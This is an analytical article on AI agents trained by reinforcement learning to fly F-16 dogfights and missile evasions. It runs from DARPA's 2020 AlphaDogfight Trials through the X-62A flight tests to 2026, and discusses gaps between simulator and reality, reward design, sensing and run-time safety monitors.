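DARPA selected eight teams, including a university institute, several small companies and Lockheed Martin. Some used hand-written rules and others relied entirely on learning. At the first trial, in November 2019, the agents struggled to fly. By the second, in January 2020, their flying strongly resembled basic fighter maneuvers, according to pilots cited by the program's manager, Colonel Daniel Javorsek. The finals took place online from August 18 to 20. Heron beat Aurora Flight Sciences 17–2 in the semifinal and Lockheed Martin 16–4 in the final, in matches of 20 fights. Against other programs,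 Heron's agent scored 213 kills and died 16 times, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

The human opponent, whom DARPA identified only by his call sign, Banger, was a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course with more than 2,000 hours in the F-16. He wore a virtual-reality headset and lost all five fights without firing a shot. Most ended at the merge, when the two aircraft first pass each other. Pressman (2020), in *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won*, reported that the five rounds took under two minutes in total, while Aviation Week reported ten minutes, perhaps counting the pauses.

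### How Heron trained its agent

Heron's agent, Falco, was model-free, like the Atari program and unlike MuZero. Benjamin Bell, Falco's lead developer, told Aviation Week that Heron did not try to predict where either aircraft would go, because a model is hard to build and "if your model's bad, then your agent's going to end up worse". Working without a model also let Heron start training on the first day.

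Falco trained for a total of about five weeks against a league of 102 agents. The agents differed in their reward functions, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft, so a trick that beat one would not necessarily beat another. Bell credited the league with making Falco robust enough to beat any opponent, including the human. Experiments on superhuman Go programs have since tested how well such training protects an agent from an opponent that searches for its weaknesses.

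Aviation Week describes Falco's practice as billions of dogfights, as at least 4 billion training examples, and as the equivalent of 30 years of flying. These figures conflict if each example is a whole dogfight, since a billion 30-second dogfights would take about 950 years. If each example is instead a single decision, 4 billion of them at ten per second would take about 13 years, which is much closer to the 30 years reported.

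Falco sent about ten commands per second, while many rivals appeared to send the full 50. Bell believed the slower rate made the aircraft fly more smoothly and so kept its nose steadier on the target.

In earlier trials, Heron's predecessors to Falco hit the hard deck in almost half of all defensive situations. The company made eliminating these losses its main goal for the final. In the fifth fight, Banger took the duel down toward the hard deck to test whether Falco still had this weakness, and Falco stayed above the deck.

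### Lockheed Martin's layered agent

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the runner-up, Lockheed's agent, which had two layers. The lower layer held three policies, each able to fight a whole duel alone. The "control zone" policy tried to get behind the opponent and stay where the opponent could not escape it. The "aggressive shooter" took the most damaging shots from any direction, including head-on. The "conservative shooter" gave equal weight to near and distant shots and did more to avoid being hit. The upper layer was a selector that chose one of the three policies ten times a second, based on the current situation.

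Lockheed trained the three lower policies separately, with different rewards, for up to a month. It then froze them and trained the selector for up to a week, so that the selector did not have to choose among policies that were still changing. All four used soft actor-critic, a model-free algorithm that encourages exploration by adding a bonus for varied actions to the reward. The agent trained through self-play and against thirty opponents, facing the difficult ones more often. The finished selector did at least as well against each opponent as the best of the three policies did alone.

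During development, Lockheed's engineers found that moving the agent to a different type of graphics processor could change who won a fight, even when the policy, the physics and the opponent stayed the same. Given the same inputs, the network produced outputs that differed by about a millionth. The agent acted on those outputs 50 times a second, and the differences grew until the aircraft was on a different path. The engineers solved the problem by cutting the inputs to six decimal places and the commands to two. Moving an agent from a simulator to a real aircraft changes far more than the processor.

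The arena's scoring helps to explain why this agent lost to Falco. An aircraft lost health for as long as it was in its opponent's gun zone, at a rate per second that depended on the distance x in feet:

$$D(x) = \frac{3000 - x}{2500}, \qquad 500 \le x \le 3000$$

At 2,000 feet, a kill took 2.5 seconds of steady aim, but at 500 feet it took only one. Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other and the distance shrinks by c feet per second. An agent that aims perfectly all the way from 3,000 to 500 feet does a total damage of

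$$\frac{1}{c}\int_{500}^{3000} \frac{3000 - x}{2500}\, dx = \frac{1250}{c}$$

If both aircraft fly at 500 miles per hour, the closing speed c is about 1,470 feet per second, and one pass removes 85 percent of the opponent's health. If each flies slower than about 425 miles per hour, one pass destroys the opponent. The stretch from 800 to 500 feet is 12 percent of the distance but accounts for 23 percent of the damage.

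Pope and colleagues observed that Lockheed's agent seemed to break off inside 800 feet to get into a better position for the next pass, while Falco kept attacking. In most of the fights Lockheed's agent did not survive the first exchange, though Falco often came out with little health left. When Lockheed's agent did survive, it usually gained the upper hand. It scored 7 percent more shots than Falco but from farther away, which suggests that distance mattered more than steady aim in the exchanges Falco won. Bell thought Falco had won them by keeping its aim while Lockheed's agent lost it for fractions of a second.

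Pope and colleagues suspect that their own training taught the agent to break off. They had multiplied both aircraft's health by ten to give the agent more practice at shooting, which made a single pass much less decisive. They had also not told it how much health its opponent had left. Their printed reward-shaping formulas suggest another cause. At 800 feet, the reward for a hit had fallen to about 2 percent of its full value, while the penalty for being hit was still at full value. Training on those rewards would favor turning away, even though the contest's own formula made closer hits more valuable.

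### What the simulator left out

Javorsek said that "modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed" (The Next Web, *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight*, 2020). A simulated fight contains only the difficulties that somebody has programmed, and this one lacked several that matter in the air.

The simulation's largest omission was sensing. The arena gave each agent its opponent's exact position, velocity, orientation and rates of turn, with no sensor noise. A real jet must estimate these from radar, cameras or a data link, all of which are sometimes late, wrong or blocked. Falco's style of attack could tolerate only small errors. The gun zone extended one degree either side of the nose, so at 1,000 feet the center of the target had to be within about 17 feet of the line of aim. A target crossing that line at 700 feet per second covers 17 feet in a fortieth of a second.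 An agent with slightly old data would therefore have to predict the target's movement, which Heron had avoided.

The laboratory tried to give Banger information equivalent to the agent's. His headset showed the range, closing speed and relative altitude. An icon pointed to the opponent when it was out of view, and the display flashed red when he was being hit. But he had to read all this while flying, whereas the agent received it as numbers it could use at once. DeMay and colleagues themselves list perfect state information among the contest's "unrealistic characteristics".

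No published test appears to show how Falco would have done with noisy or delayed data, so the size of this advantage is unknown. Research on a different task suggests it could be large. Dantas and colleagues trained networks to copy a pilot's ground-attack maneuver, and their best network reproduced 97 percent of the variation in the pilot's commands. Without velocities and accelerations as inputs, which an aircraft must estimate or compute, the figure fell to 67 percent. For a simpler network with no memory of earlier moments, it fell from 73 to 32 percent.

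The gun was unrealistic too. Each aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside an invisible cone that extended 3,000 feet from its nose. The cone was probably about 17 feet wide at 500 feet and 105 feet wide at 3,000, or about twice the 50-foot length of an F-16. These widths assume a full angle of 2 degrees, the figure given by Pope and colleagues, who rewarded hits only within one degree of the nose. Aviation Week calls it a 1-degree cone, which would make it about 52 feet wide at the far end if one degree were the full angle.

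Real shells take about a second to travel 3,000 feet. A jet at 500 miles per hour moves more than 700 feet in that time, so a pilot shooting at a crossing target has to aim well ahead of it. With the cone, the agents were rewarded for pointing at the target's current position, which they knew exactly. The cone also never ran out of ammunition, so they lost nothing by trying for a hit lasting a few hundredths of a second. Bell said the cone meant Heron didn't have to teach Falco when to pull the trigger, a skill for which training data are "really sparse".

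The simulator also enforced no minimum distance between aircraft. In training, American fighter pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other or take gun shots from nearly head-on, at angles above 135 degrees. Both aircraft broke these limits "routinely", according to Javorsek, and Heron's agent sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. The scoring formula encouraged close passes because the damage rate kept rising as the distance fell to 500 feet. Two jets 500 feet apart and closing at 1,470 feet per second will meet in a third of a second, far too soon to open a 500-foot gap.

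Physical strain doesn't affect a program, so its absence probably helped the human. Banger sat in a chair, and The Next Web reported that he pulled up to 9 g in the last fight, which in a real jet would have pressed him into his seat with nine times his weight. But GTRI (2020), the Georgia Tech institute whose team finished sixth, pointed out that fighter pilots don't usually train in virtual reality and that the result might have been different in their own surroundings.

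### Would the training rules matter in war?

A defender of Falco could argue that the 500-foot bubble and the limit on head-on shots are peacetime rules an enemy would not respect, so an agent that ignores them may be closer to real combat than a pilot who obeys them. Banger partly agreed. He said that the rules build habits, that he might not be comfortable taking a head-on shot or risking a collision, and that the AI would exploit this. On this view, the contest exposed a weakness in how pilots train.

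The reply is more convincing for the angle of the shot than for the distance. The Center for Public Integrity notes that the 500-foot rule also has a purpose in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris and lose an engine. The simulated arena had no such hazard, and damage had no effect on an aircraft until it reached 1 on the health score. Falco often beat Lockheed's agent with little health left. Those wins counted as much as easy ones in the contest, but a real jet that takes that many hits may not make it back to base.

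Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on whether a pilot is aboard. An air force might accept it for a cheap uncrewed aircraft, and Banger said he would love to have an autonomous system take the head-on shot for him. Pope and colleagues recommend their own, more cautious agent as a wingman when self-preservation matters most. The training rules would not apply in war, but some of the dangers behind them would remain, and the simulator included neither the rules nor the dangers.

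### Five fights against a pilot who could learn

Unlike Banger, the agents could not learn during the matches, so any weakness he found in one fight would still have been there in the next. He changed his tactics after watching the earlier rounds, and in the fifth fight he maneuvered hard enough to survive the first passes. But five fights lasting a few minutes gave him little time to find a weakness, and Heron had trained for five weeks.

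An agent with only a 55 percent chance of winning each fight would win five in a row about one time in twenty. The pilot never got a shot and most of the fights ended within seconds, which is better evidence of the agent's superiority than the score.

Other agents seem to have done just as well. The first version of *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) reports that Lockheed's agent was one of four to beat the instructor pilot, also by 5–0. Lockheed's agent had lost 16–4 to Falco, so if it too swept the pilot, Falco's win owed much to conditions that all the agents shared, such as perfect information and a simulated gun that fired no bullets.

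DARPA's acting deputy director, David Honey, said in his opening speech before the final that the tools were ready for weapons designers to use. DeMay and colleagues later wrote more cautiously that technical and cultural challenges remained. The trials showed that learning can produce precise control and effective tactics in an accurate model of an F-16's flight, but they provided almost no evidence about sensing or real gunnery because the arena included neither.

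### Newer simulators and other aircraft

Later research has mostly moved toward larger fights, longer ranges and more types of aircraft. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) trained mixed teams of F-16s and A-4 Skyhawks, an older and slower jet, in an arena also based on JSBSim. As in Lockheed's design, an upper policy chose among three lower ones, for attacking, gaining position and fleeing. The teams won 90 percent of three-against-three fights and 83 percent of ten-against-ten fights, while agents with a single policy instead of this hierarchy, trained directly against the same kind of opponents, won none.

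This work simulates flight physics in detail, but its gun model is cruder than the one used in 2020. The gun covers a zone 3.5 kilometers long and 8 degrees wide, about 490 meters across at the far end, and an aircraft inside it has an 80 percent chance of being destroyed at each simulation step. Hitting a target therefore requires hardly any aim. The opponents also flew with policies from the same training program, so the win rates are little evidence of performance against opponents trained elsewhere.

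Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, connected similar agents to VR-Forces, a simulator that defense organizations use, so that people could fly with or against them. VR-Forces can compute how the aircraft responds to the agent's commands, which means the policy runs under physics it wasn't trained on. Alternatively, JSBSim can keep computing the motion and send VR-Forces only the resulting positions, so the physics is the same as in training. The paper reports no win rates from VR-Forces for either method.

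Sun and Tan (2026), in *BVR Sim*, measured transfer between aircraft directly. Their simulator covers combat beyond visual range, in which aircraft fire missiles at opponents that the pilots cannot see. The policy commands missile launches and changes of heading, altitude or speed. A conventional controller, with settings for each type of aircraft, converts these changes into stick and throttle movements. Sun and Tan trained one policy only on the F-16 and another on five types, then froze both and tested them on each type in 960 duels against a fixed scripted opponent. The table shows the percentage of duels won.

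| Aircraft flown | F-16-only policy, controller set for each aircraft | F-16-only policy, F-16 controller settings throughout | Policy trained on all five, controller set for each aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 52.8 | 53.1 | 65.9 |
| F-15 | 47.4 | 24.9 | 52.9 |
| F/A-18 | 22.0 | 1.9 | 33.5 |
| F-22 | 80.1 | 0.0 | 77.1 |
| F-4N | 32.5 | 26.0 | 47.1 |
| Average without the F-16 | 45.5 | 13.2 | 52.7 |

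The F-16-only policy averaged 45.5 percent on the four aircraft it had not trained on, not far below its result on the F-16. Much of this success came from controllers set for each aircraft. When the controllers kept the F-16's settings, the average fell to 13.2 percent, and the policy won none of its 960 duels in the F-22. The experiment shows that tactics can carry over to a new aircraft, but only after engineers who know that aircraft supply the right controller settings.

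The average also mixes the skill of the policy with the quality of the aircraft. The F-16-only policy won more often in the F-22 than in the F-16, presumably because the F-22 is the better fighter. A simple scripted program's win rate also rose between the two aircraft, from 32 to 44 percent. The policy trained on all five types is a fairer standard. By that standard, lack of practice lowered the F-16-only policy's win rate by about 15 points in the F-4N, 12 in the F/A-18 and none in the F-22. The policy trained on all five also did better in the F-16 than the F-16-only policy, which fits the case for domain randomization. But Sun and Tan could recover only summary figures from older experiments, without repeated training runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

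### Why flight is stronger evidence

Suppose a policy trained on the simulated F-16 is to fly a real F-22. Its sim-to-real gap has two parts, where J again stands for the average score:

$$J_{\text{sim F-16}} - J_{\text{real F-22}} = \left(J_{\text{sim F-16}} - J_{\text{sim F-22}}\right) + \left(J_{\text{sim F-22}} - J_{\text{real F-22}}\right)$$

An experiment like Sun and Tan's measures only the first bracket. With win rates as scores, that bracket is 53 minus 80, or −27 points, so the policy seems to gain from the move. The second bracket could still be large. If the simulator's missiles fly too far or its radar never loses a target, both simulated aircraft benefit, so the error largely cancels out of the first bracket but remains in full in the second. Adding more simulated aircraft does not help, because they share the same missiles, radar, weather and opponent.

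Sun and Tan acknowledge that their radar and missile data are simplified and that they model electronic warfare, communications, terrain, weather and countermeasures incompletely. Dantas and colleagues, whose agents also fight beyond visual range, have not compared their agents' behavior with real flight data or tested the software on an aircraft's own hardware. They say hardware tests are the next step toward deployment.

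Testing transfer in simulation is more useful for finding failures than for confirming success. A policy that loses every duel in a simulated F-22 because its controller has the wrong settings is very unlikely to do better in a real one, and running the simulation costs almost nothing. A success shows only that the policy tolerates the differences its designers thought to include. Real flight also exposes it to differences they did not know about. In 2022, DARPA's program began putting agents in control of a real jet, the X-62A.

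## From simulator to real jet: the X-62A flight tests, 2022–2026

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Engineers load a mathematical model of another aircraft, such as the MQ-20 drone, and the jet responds to the stick as that aircraft would. The Air Force has only one X-62A, which first flew in 1992. Many people still call it by its older name, VISTA (Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft). The Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California uses it to train test pilots. In the early 2020s, an upgrade added the System for Autonomous Control of Simulation, which lets a program fly the jet through the computers it uses to imitate other aircraft. Safety pilots ride along and can disengage the program.

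The agents in DARPA's program gave stick, rudder and throttle commands, as a pilot does, and the jet's flight-control computer moved the control surfaces. Search (2025) explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that an F-16 by design does not return to steady flight after a disturbance. The computer corrects it continuously, and leaving this work to the computer probably narrowed the gap between simulator and aircraft. In Sun and Tan's simulated duels, tactics carried over well to new aircraft only when a conventional controller suited to each aircraft handled the detailed flying, and a real F-16 comes with such a controller.

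### From software to hardware to flight

An agent reached the X-62A in stages. In software-in-the-loop testing, the agent and the simulated jet both run as programs on ordinary computers. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, real aircraft hardware joins the simulation, so engineers can find signals that arrive late or computers that behave unexpectedly. Lockheed Martin's team had run into such a problem before the 2020 contest, when a different graphics processor changed who won some of its simulated fights. The agent flies the real jet only after these tests, with pilots aboard. DARPA had also planned to test agents on smaller aircraft, but it went straight to the full-size jet and saved a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

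Search, an Air Force test pilot, describes the process as slow and expensive. It involved dozens of organizations and months of detailed planning, and preparing an agent could take years. A joint Air Force and MIT team took six months to get a new type of neural network into the air, which was fast for the program. Every team also had to use a fixed set of observations, actions and tasks, so the flights could not show whether a different design would have transferred better.

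Shield AI, one of the companies, had bought Heron Systems, the winner of the 2020 contest. It trained its agents in a similar way, in millions of simulated dogfights a day against a league of increasingly capable opponents. According to Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, before an agent flew a real aircraft, the company expected it to kill its opponent in more than 90 percent of offensive fights and to die in fewer than 10 percent of defensive ones. The engineers also measured how smoothly it flew, how efficiently it used g-forces and how accurately it aimed.

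In flight, the rules required aircraft to stay at or above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet apart. Breaking either rule was grounds for a "knock-it-off" call, which ends a practice fight. The 2020 simulation set the minimum altitude at 1,000 feet and enforced no separation.

The percentages are harder to interpret than the distances. Shield AI does not say how good the simulated opponents were or how large an advantage the agent started with, so a 90 percent kill rate means little. It also gives no required win rate for fights that start evenly, such as a head-on pass, where Falco had won most of its fights in 2020. The criteria make sense as a way to keep weak agents off an expensive aircraft, but they do not predict how often an agent would beat a real pilot.

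### Simulated opponents, December 2022

The first flights took place from December 1 to 16, 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counted 12 flight tests, which its own program shared with DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program. DARPA tested agents for close-range combat, and AFRL tested its own agents for combat beyond visual range. The close-range agents came from Shield AI, EpiSci, PhysicsAI and the Johns Hopkins laboratory that had built the 2020 arena. Engineers could swap agents in minutes, so pilots sometimes tested both programs' agents within hours of each other.

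The real jet flew against simulated opponents. Software computed each enemy aircraft's position and whether a simulated weapon hit it. The flights therefore tested whether the agents could handle flying a real F-16, including delays and turbulence, while everything else stayed much as it had been in training.

Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed DARPA's program, reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA's announcement does not describe or quantify the differences, so outsiders can tell that the agents handled the change from simulated to real flight well enough to keep flying, but not how much performance they lost.

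### Dogfights with a crewed F-16, 2023

In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The crews began with defensive maneuvers, moved on to offensive ones, and finished with head-on passes. In those passes, the jets closed at 1,200 miles per hour and came within 2,000 feet of each other, a distance they would cover in 1.1 seconds at that speed.

Kohler (2024) reported in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that during these dogfights, the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the agent. DARPA also stated that the X-62A never broke human pilots' norms for safe flight. In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the jet while an agent flew it. Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that the jet pursued a crewed aircraft at more than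 550 miles per hour.

The results of the dogfights are not public. Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, declined to give them for reasons of national security. Hefron argued that asking who won misses much of the tests' purpose, as reported in Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. That is fair for a program meant to find out whether people can trust such an agent with an aircraft. But without the results, the flights publicly support only a claim about safe control, and the public evidence for tactical skill still comes mostly from simulators.

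Kohler reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. He does not divide the changes between the agents and the software around them. The team flew, found problems, changed the software and flew again, sometimes within a day, so the flights tested successive versions of the system.

### An agent that closed in too fast

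Shield AI describes one such problem from early test flights, in which pilots found that the agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They recommended a rule of thumb that limits the closing speed according to the distance. The engineers built this limit into the training, and the company reports that precision and safety improved immediately.

Shield AI has not published the rule, but a hypothetical one shows how it could help. Suppose the agent may close at most a tenth of the remaining distance each second. It may approach at up to 300 feet per second from 3,000 feet away, but only 100 feet per second from 1,000 feet. If neither jet turns, a collision is always at least ten seconds away. The slower approach also leaves more time to aim, because getting from 3,000 feet to 1,000 takes 11 seconds instead of the less than 7 it would take at a constant 300 feet per second.

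The reward may have been at fault here, although Shield AI presents this as an example of a mismatch between simulation and real flight. In the 2020 contest, closer hits did more damage and a reckless approach carried no penalty. An agent trained on similar scoring would rush in even if the simulator were perfect. The fix supports this explanation, since the engineers added a constraint and Shield AI mentions no correction to the simulated physics. But the agent's aim improved along with its safety. If rushing in spoiled its aim in the air, the agent should have learned to slow down in an accurate simulator without a pilot's advice, so the simulator may have contributed as well.

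### Position by data link

The agents in the 2023 dogfights located their opponent from data it transmitted, not with sensors. Both jets carried extra pods, and the crewed F-16 used its pod to send its position and motion to the X-62A, Hefron told reporters, according to The War Zone's *Next big challenge for AI dogfighting is keeping track of enemies*. The X-62A had no sensors that could have tracked an opponent all the way around the aircraft.

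Hefron pointed out that the transmitted data were noisier than in a simulation. The agents therefore passed a somewhat harder test than Falco did in 2020, when the arena supplied exact positions. But an enemy would not transmit its position, and even a noisy data link is much easier to use than a sensor. The link keeps working when the opponent is behind the tail or in front of the sun. A radar in the nose covers only a cone ahead of the aircraft, and an ordinary camera gives a direction but no distance. The War Zone adds that position reports from other aircraft can merge when two fighters are very close together.

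Valpiani defended the arrangement as good test practice. If engineers change the aircraft, the sensors and the opponent at once and the agent fails, they cannot tell which change caused the failure. He said the team found many deviations from simulation even with what he called perfect state data. Starting with a data link was sound for this reason, but it meant that the dogfights tested motion and delay in a real aircraft and very little of the sensing gap.

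Much work remained, including on how an agent finds its opponent. The agent could receive a description of the opponent in fewer than 100 numbers, while real sensors may produce megabits of data every second. Someone has to decide how to reduce that data to a short description. Warning receivers report threats that do not exist, infrared cameras lose aircraft that stand out poorly against the sky, and jamming can remove satellite navigation. An agent trained only on a steady list of correct numbers has not learned to handle these problems.

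Using a human opponent instead of a scripted or simulated enemy narrowed another gap. But the pilot flew a familiar type of aircraft under agreed safety rules and helped the agent by broadcasting his position.

### How a run-time safety monitor works

Engineers could change the agents so quickly because a separate system helped keep the aircraft safe. An official of the laboratory's program said the X-62A's safety trip system let the team fly an agent, revise it and fly it again within hours without new airworthiness problems. Such a system is a run-time safety monitor, simpler software that checks another controller's commands in flight and overrides unsafe ones. It works without an explanation of why a neural network issued a command. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls this approach the most likely near-term route to certifying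 advanced controllers, until engineers can prove properties of neural networks directly.

The simplest monitors take over control completely when they detect danger. The F-16's automatic ground-avoidance system, for example, predicts the flight path and, if that path ends in a crash, rolls the wings level and pulls up. This works well for rare emergencies, but a jet in a dogfight often flies close to its limits, and a monitor that took over each time would keep interrupting the fight.

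Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a monitor for the X-62A that takes over gradually. They call it Guardrails. It continuously asks what would happen if the aircraft began a backup maneuver now, in this case a level turn of 180 degrees. It computes the path of that turn over the next T seconds and finds the smallest safety margin along it:

$$m = \min\left\{\, h_b\big(x_b(T)\big),\; \min_{0 \le \theta \le T} h\big(x_b(\theta)\big) \right\}$$

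Here x_b(θ) is the predicted state of the aircraft θ seconds into the turn, and h is its distance from the nearest limit, such as an altitude floor or the edge of the permitted airspace. The term h_b checks that the turn ends in a safe condition. If m is positive, the aircraft still has a way out. Guardrails then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,m)}$$

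The "pilot" can be a person or an agent. The share λ given to the backup command is close to 0 when the margin is large and reaches 1 when the margin falls to 0. The constant β sets how late and how sharply the monitor intervenes.

Suppose the jet is diving toward its altitude floor, and β is 2, with margins measured in thousands of feet. The agent commands 0.5 g, which would steepen the dive, and the backup maneuver requires 2 g. With a margin of 2,000 feet, the backup gets 2 percent of the control and the jet flies at 0.53 g. With 500 feet left, the backup's share is 37 percent and the jet flies at about 1.05 g. At zero margin, the jet flies at 2 g whatever the agent commands.

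### Overshoot and oscillation in the monitor's own tests

The mathematics guarantees that the aircraft never crosses a limit, provided that it moves exactly as the monitor's model predicts. The model is deliberately simple, treating the jet as a single point and ignoring wind, because the monitor has to recompute the path continuously in flight. Like the simulator, the model therefore differs from the real aircraft.

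Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62A in September 2024, in 14 test points over five flights. A human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits by flying at a virtual fence and descending toward the minimum altitude. Guardrails kept the jet inside the fence and between 18,700 and 22,700 feet.

It did slightly worse with g-forces. The limit was 4 g, and the monitor simply refused to command more. In its model, the actual load N follows the commanded load u according to

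$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{u - N}{\tau}$$

where τ is the delay constant. The load moves toward the command, slows down as it gets closer and never passes it, so a command of at most 4 g should mean a load of at most 4 g. The real jet responds in a more complicated way, and the measured load overshot the limits by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues suggest leaving a margin below the true limit or using a better model of the jet's response.

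The aircraft also bounced gently up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. Each push reduced the margin, so the monitor took more control and moved the jet away from the limit. As the margin grew, the monitor returned control to the pilot, who pushed again. Stronger intervention by the monitor would reduce the bouncing, but the team chose to leave the pilot more control near the limit.

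Neither fault was dangerous in these tests, but both matter for agents. An agent that has never trained with the monitor may keep pushing against a limit, as the pilot did on purpose. The flights did not test an agent with the monitor, because a person flew every time. They also did not cover collisions with other aircraft, the most obvious danger in a dogfight, which Singletary and colleagues leave for future work.

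*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyzes the safety of a planned test in which a neural network would fly as a wingman, and it addresses these dangers with layers of protection. A monitor handles collision avoidance and the boundaries of the test area, a safety pilot watches the monitor, and the two aircraft stay far enough apart for the pilot to recover. The plan tests the monitor with both a scripted controller and the neural network, so that engineers can distinguish monitor failures from odd network behavior.

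A monitor of this kind can keep an agent from crashing, but it doesn't make the agent's tactics effective, because an agent that stayed at a safe altitude would never trigger it, even if it lost every fight.

### Real maneuvers against simulated missiles

In 2025, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on Have Remy, a project that trained agents to dodge surface-to-air missiles. Lockheed had flown an agent on a small L-29 jet in 2024, but that agent gave only heading, speed and altitude commands (Lockheed Martin, *Skunk Works® Demonstrates AI for Air-to-Air Tactical Intercepts*, 2024). On the X-62A, the company's software controlled the aircraft directly for the first time. Lockheed announced the results in February 2026.

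The project was an explicit test of domain randomization. Lockheed built dozens of agents and trained them in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions. Flight test engineer James Wang told Aerospace America that the hope was for the real jet's behavior to fall within the range of those variations. The Aviationist reported that the training used billions of simulated missions and took hours. The best agents moved on to more detailed simulators, where the students sat in a cockpit and watched the maneuvers they would later experience in the air.

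The tests covered at least five agents and more than 100 test points in about six flights. The crew took off, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and let the agent respond to the missile. They took back control once the agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit. Most of the maneuvers were familiar to fighter pilots, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving, but some were not. Wang recalled an agent that turned left by banking right and pushing, so that the crew floated out of their seats in a wide outside turn. A person would normally bank left and pull. There is no evidence that the agent's choice was wrong, and it might suit an uncrewed aircraft, but an agent has no reason to avoid uncomfortable maneuvers if its reward ignores comfort.

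The missiles existed only in software. The test began with a simulated warning, so no sensor had to detect anything, although Defense One (2026) wrote that the onboard AI detected the missile. A real missile might also have a better seeker or steer differently from the simulated one, and the test could not show how the agent would respond. Because the flights used a real jet but a simulated threat, they measured only part of the gap between simulation and reality.

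The participants wanted to know whether the training method carried over to the aircraft, and they agree that it did. They stress that the agents were not expected to dodge every missile, and that in some scenarios no escape was possible. Lockheed calls the transfer to the aircraft "robust", but the published accounts do not compare how often the agents escaped in simulation and in flight, which would show how robust it was.

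The project also tested software that checks whether an agent performs in flight as it did in simulation, according to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit*. The company has not explained how the software works. One simple way would be to give the simulator the same starting position and commands as the real jet, and measure the difference between them every second. If the real jet rolls more slowly than the simulated one, the difference grows and engineers know what to correct. Software like this checks for unfamiliar conditions, which can arise long before the danger that a run-time safety monitor checks for.

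Comparing the simulator with the real jet can reveal differences only in things that exist in both, such as a sluggish aileron. It would not show that the simulated missile turns less sharply than an enemy's real one, because the training and the test use the same simulated missile.

### The Gripen E

In 2025, the Swedish aircraft maker Saab and the German defense company Helsing tested Helsing's agent, Centaur, on the Gripen E, a fighter already in production. They reported three flights between May 28 and June 3, with a pilot aboard. The agent maneuvered the jet in fights beyond visual range and signaled when the pilot should fire. On the third flight, the opponent was a real Gripen D.

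In the Gripen flights, the agent faced a real aircraft, while the American agents that fought beyond visual range on the X-62A in December 2022 faced only simulated ones. But at longer range an agent has more time to decide, and small errors in aim or position matter less than they do in a gunfight. The Gripen flights therefore provide little evidence about the fast, close maneuvering that the X-62A tested in 2023.

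The United States has since moved to ordinary fighters too. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a kit called VENOM, which automates the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. The pilot can use a switch to hand over control and take it back.

### The first intercepts with a real sensor

In April 2026, an agent on the X-62A used an infrared search-and-track sensor, which detects an aircraft's heat, to find a T-38 training jet with a pilot aboard. The sensor was carried in Lockheed's Legion Pod. The agent carried out 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). D'Urso (2026) reported in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* that the Air Force revealed the tests only in August.

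This was the first substantial test of the sensing gap on the X-62A. The target no longer had to transmit its position, and the agent had to work with what the pod delivered. Lockheed describes this as "targeting information", which suggests that other software had already picked out the target and estimated its track, so the agent probably did not receive a raw image.

An intercept is also easier than a dogfight. *USAF Demonstrates AI-Controlled Fighter Intercepts* (Bailey, 2026) describes the goal as reaching "a tactical intercept position", where a close fight might begin. The Air Force's account, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler), does not mention how the target flew, whether it tried to escape, or how often the sensor lost it.

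The X-62A will next get a radar, RTX's PhantomStrike, to measure the distance to a target and how quickly that distance is changing. An infrared sensor alone does not measure either directly. With the radar, an agent could search for an uncooperative aircraft and follow it at long range, but it would also have to deal with false returns and lost tracks in flight, which DARPA's agents never had to do in 2023. The radar will help less in a close dogfight, where the opponent spends much of the time outside the cone it covers ahead of the nose. The upgrade was still unfinished in October 2026, when InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026) reported more than 30 proposals for test flights in fiscal years 2027 and 2028.

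| X-62A test | Opponent or threat | How the agent knew where it was |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Simulated aircraft | Software supplied the position |
| September 2023 | Crewed F-16, close range | The opponent transmitted its position |
| Fall 2025 | Simulated missile | Software supplied the warning |
| April 2026 | Crewed T-38, intercepts only | Infrared sensor on the X-62A |

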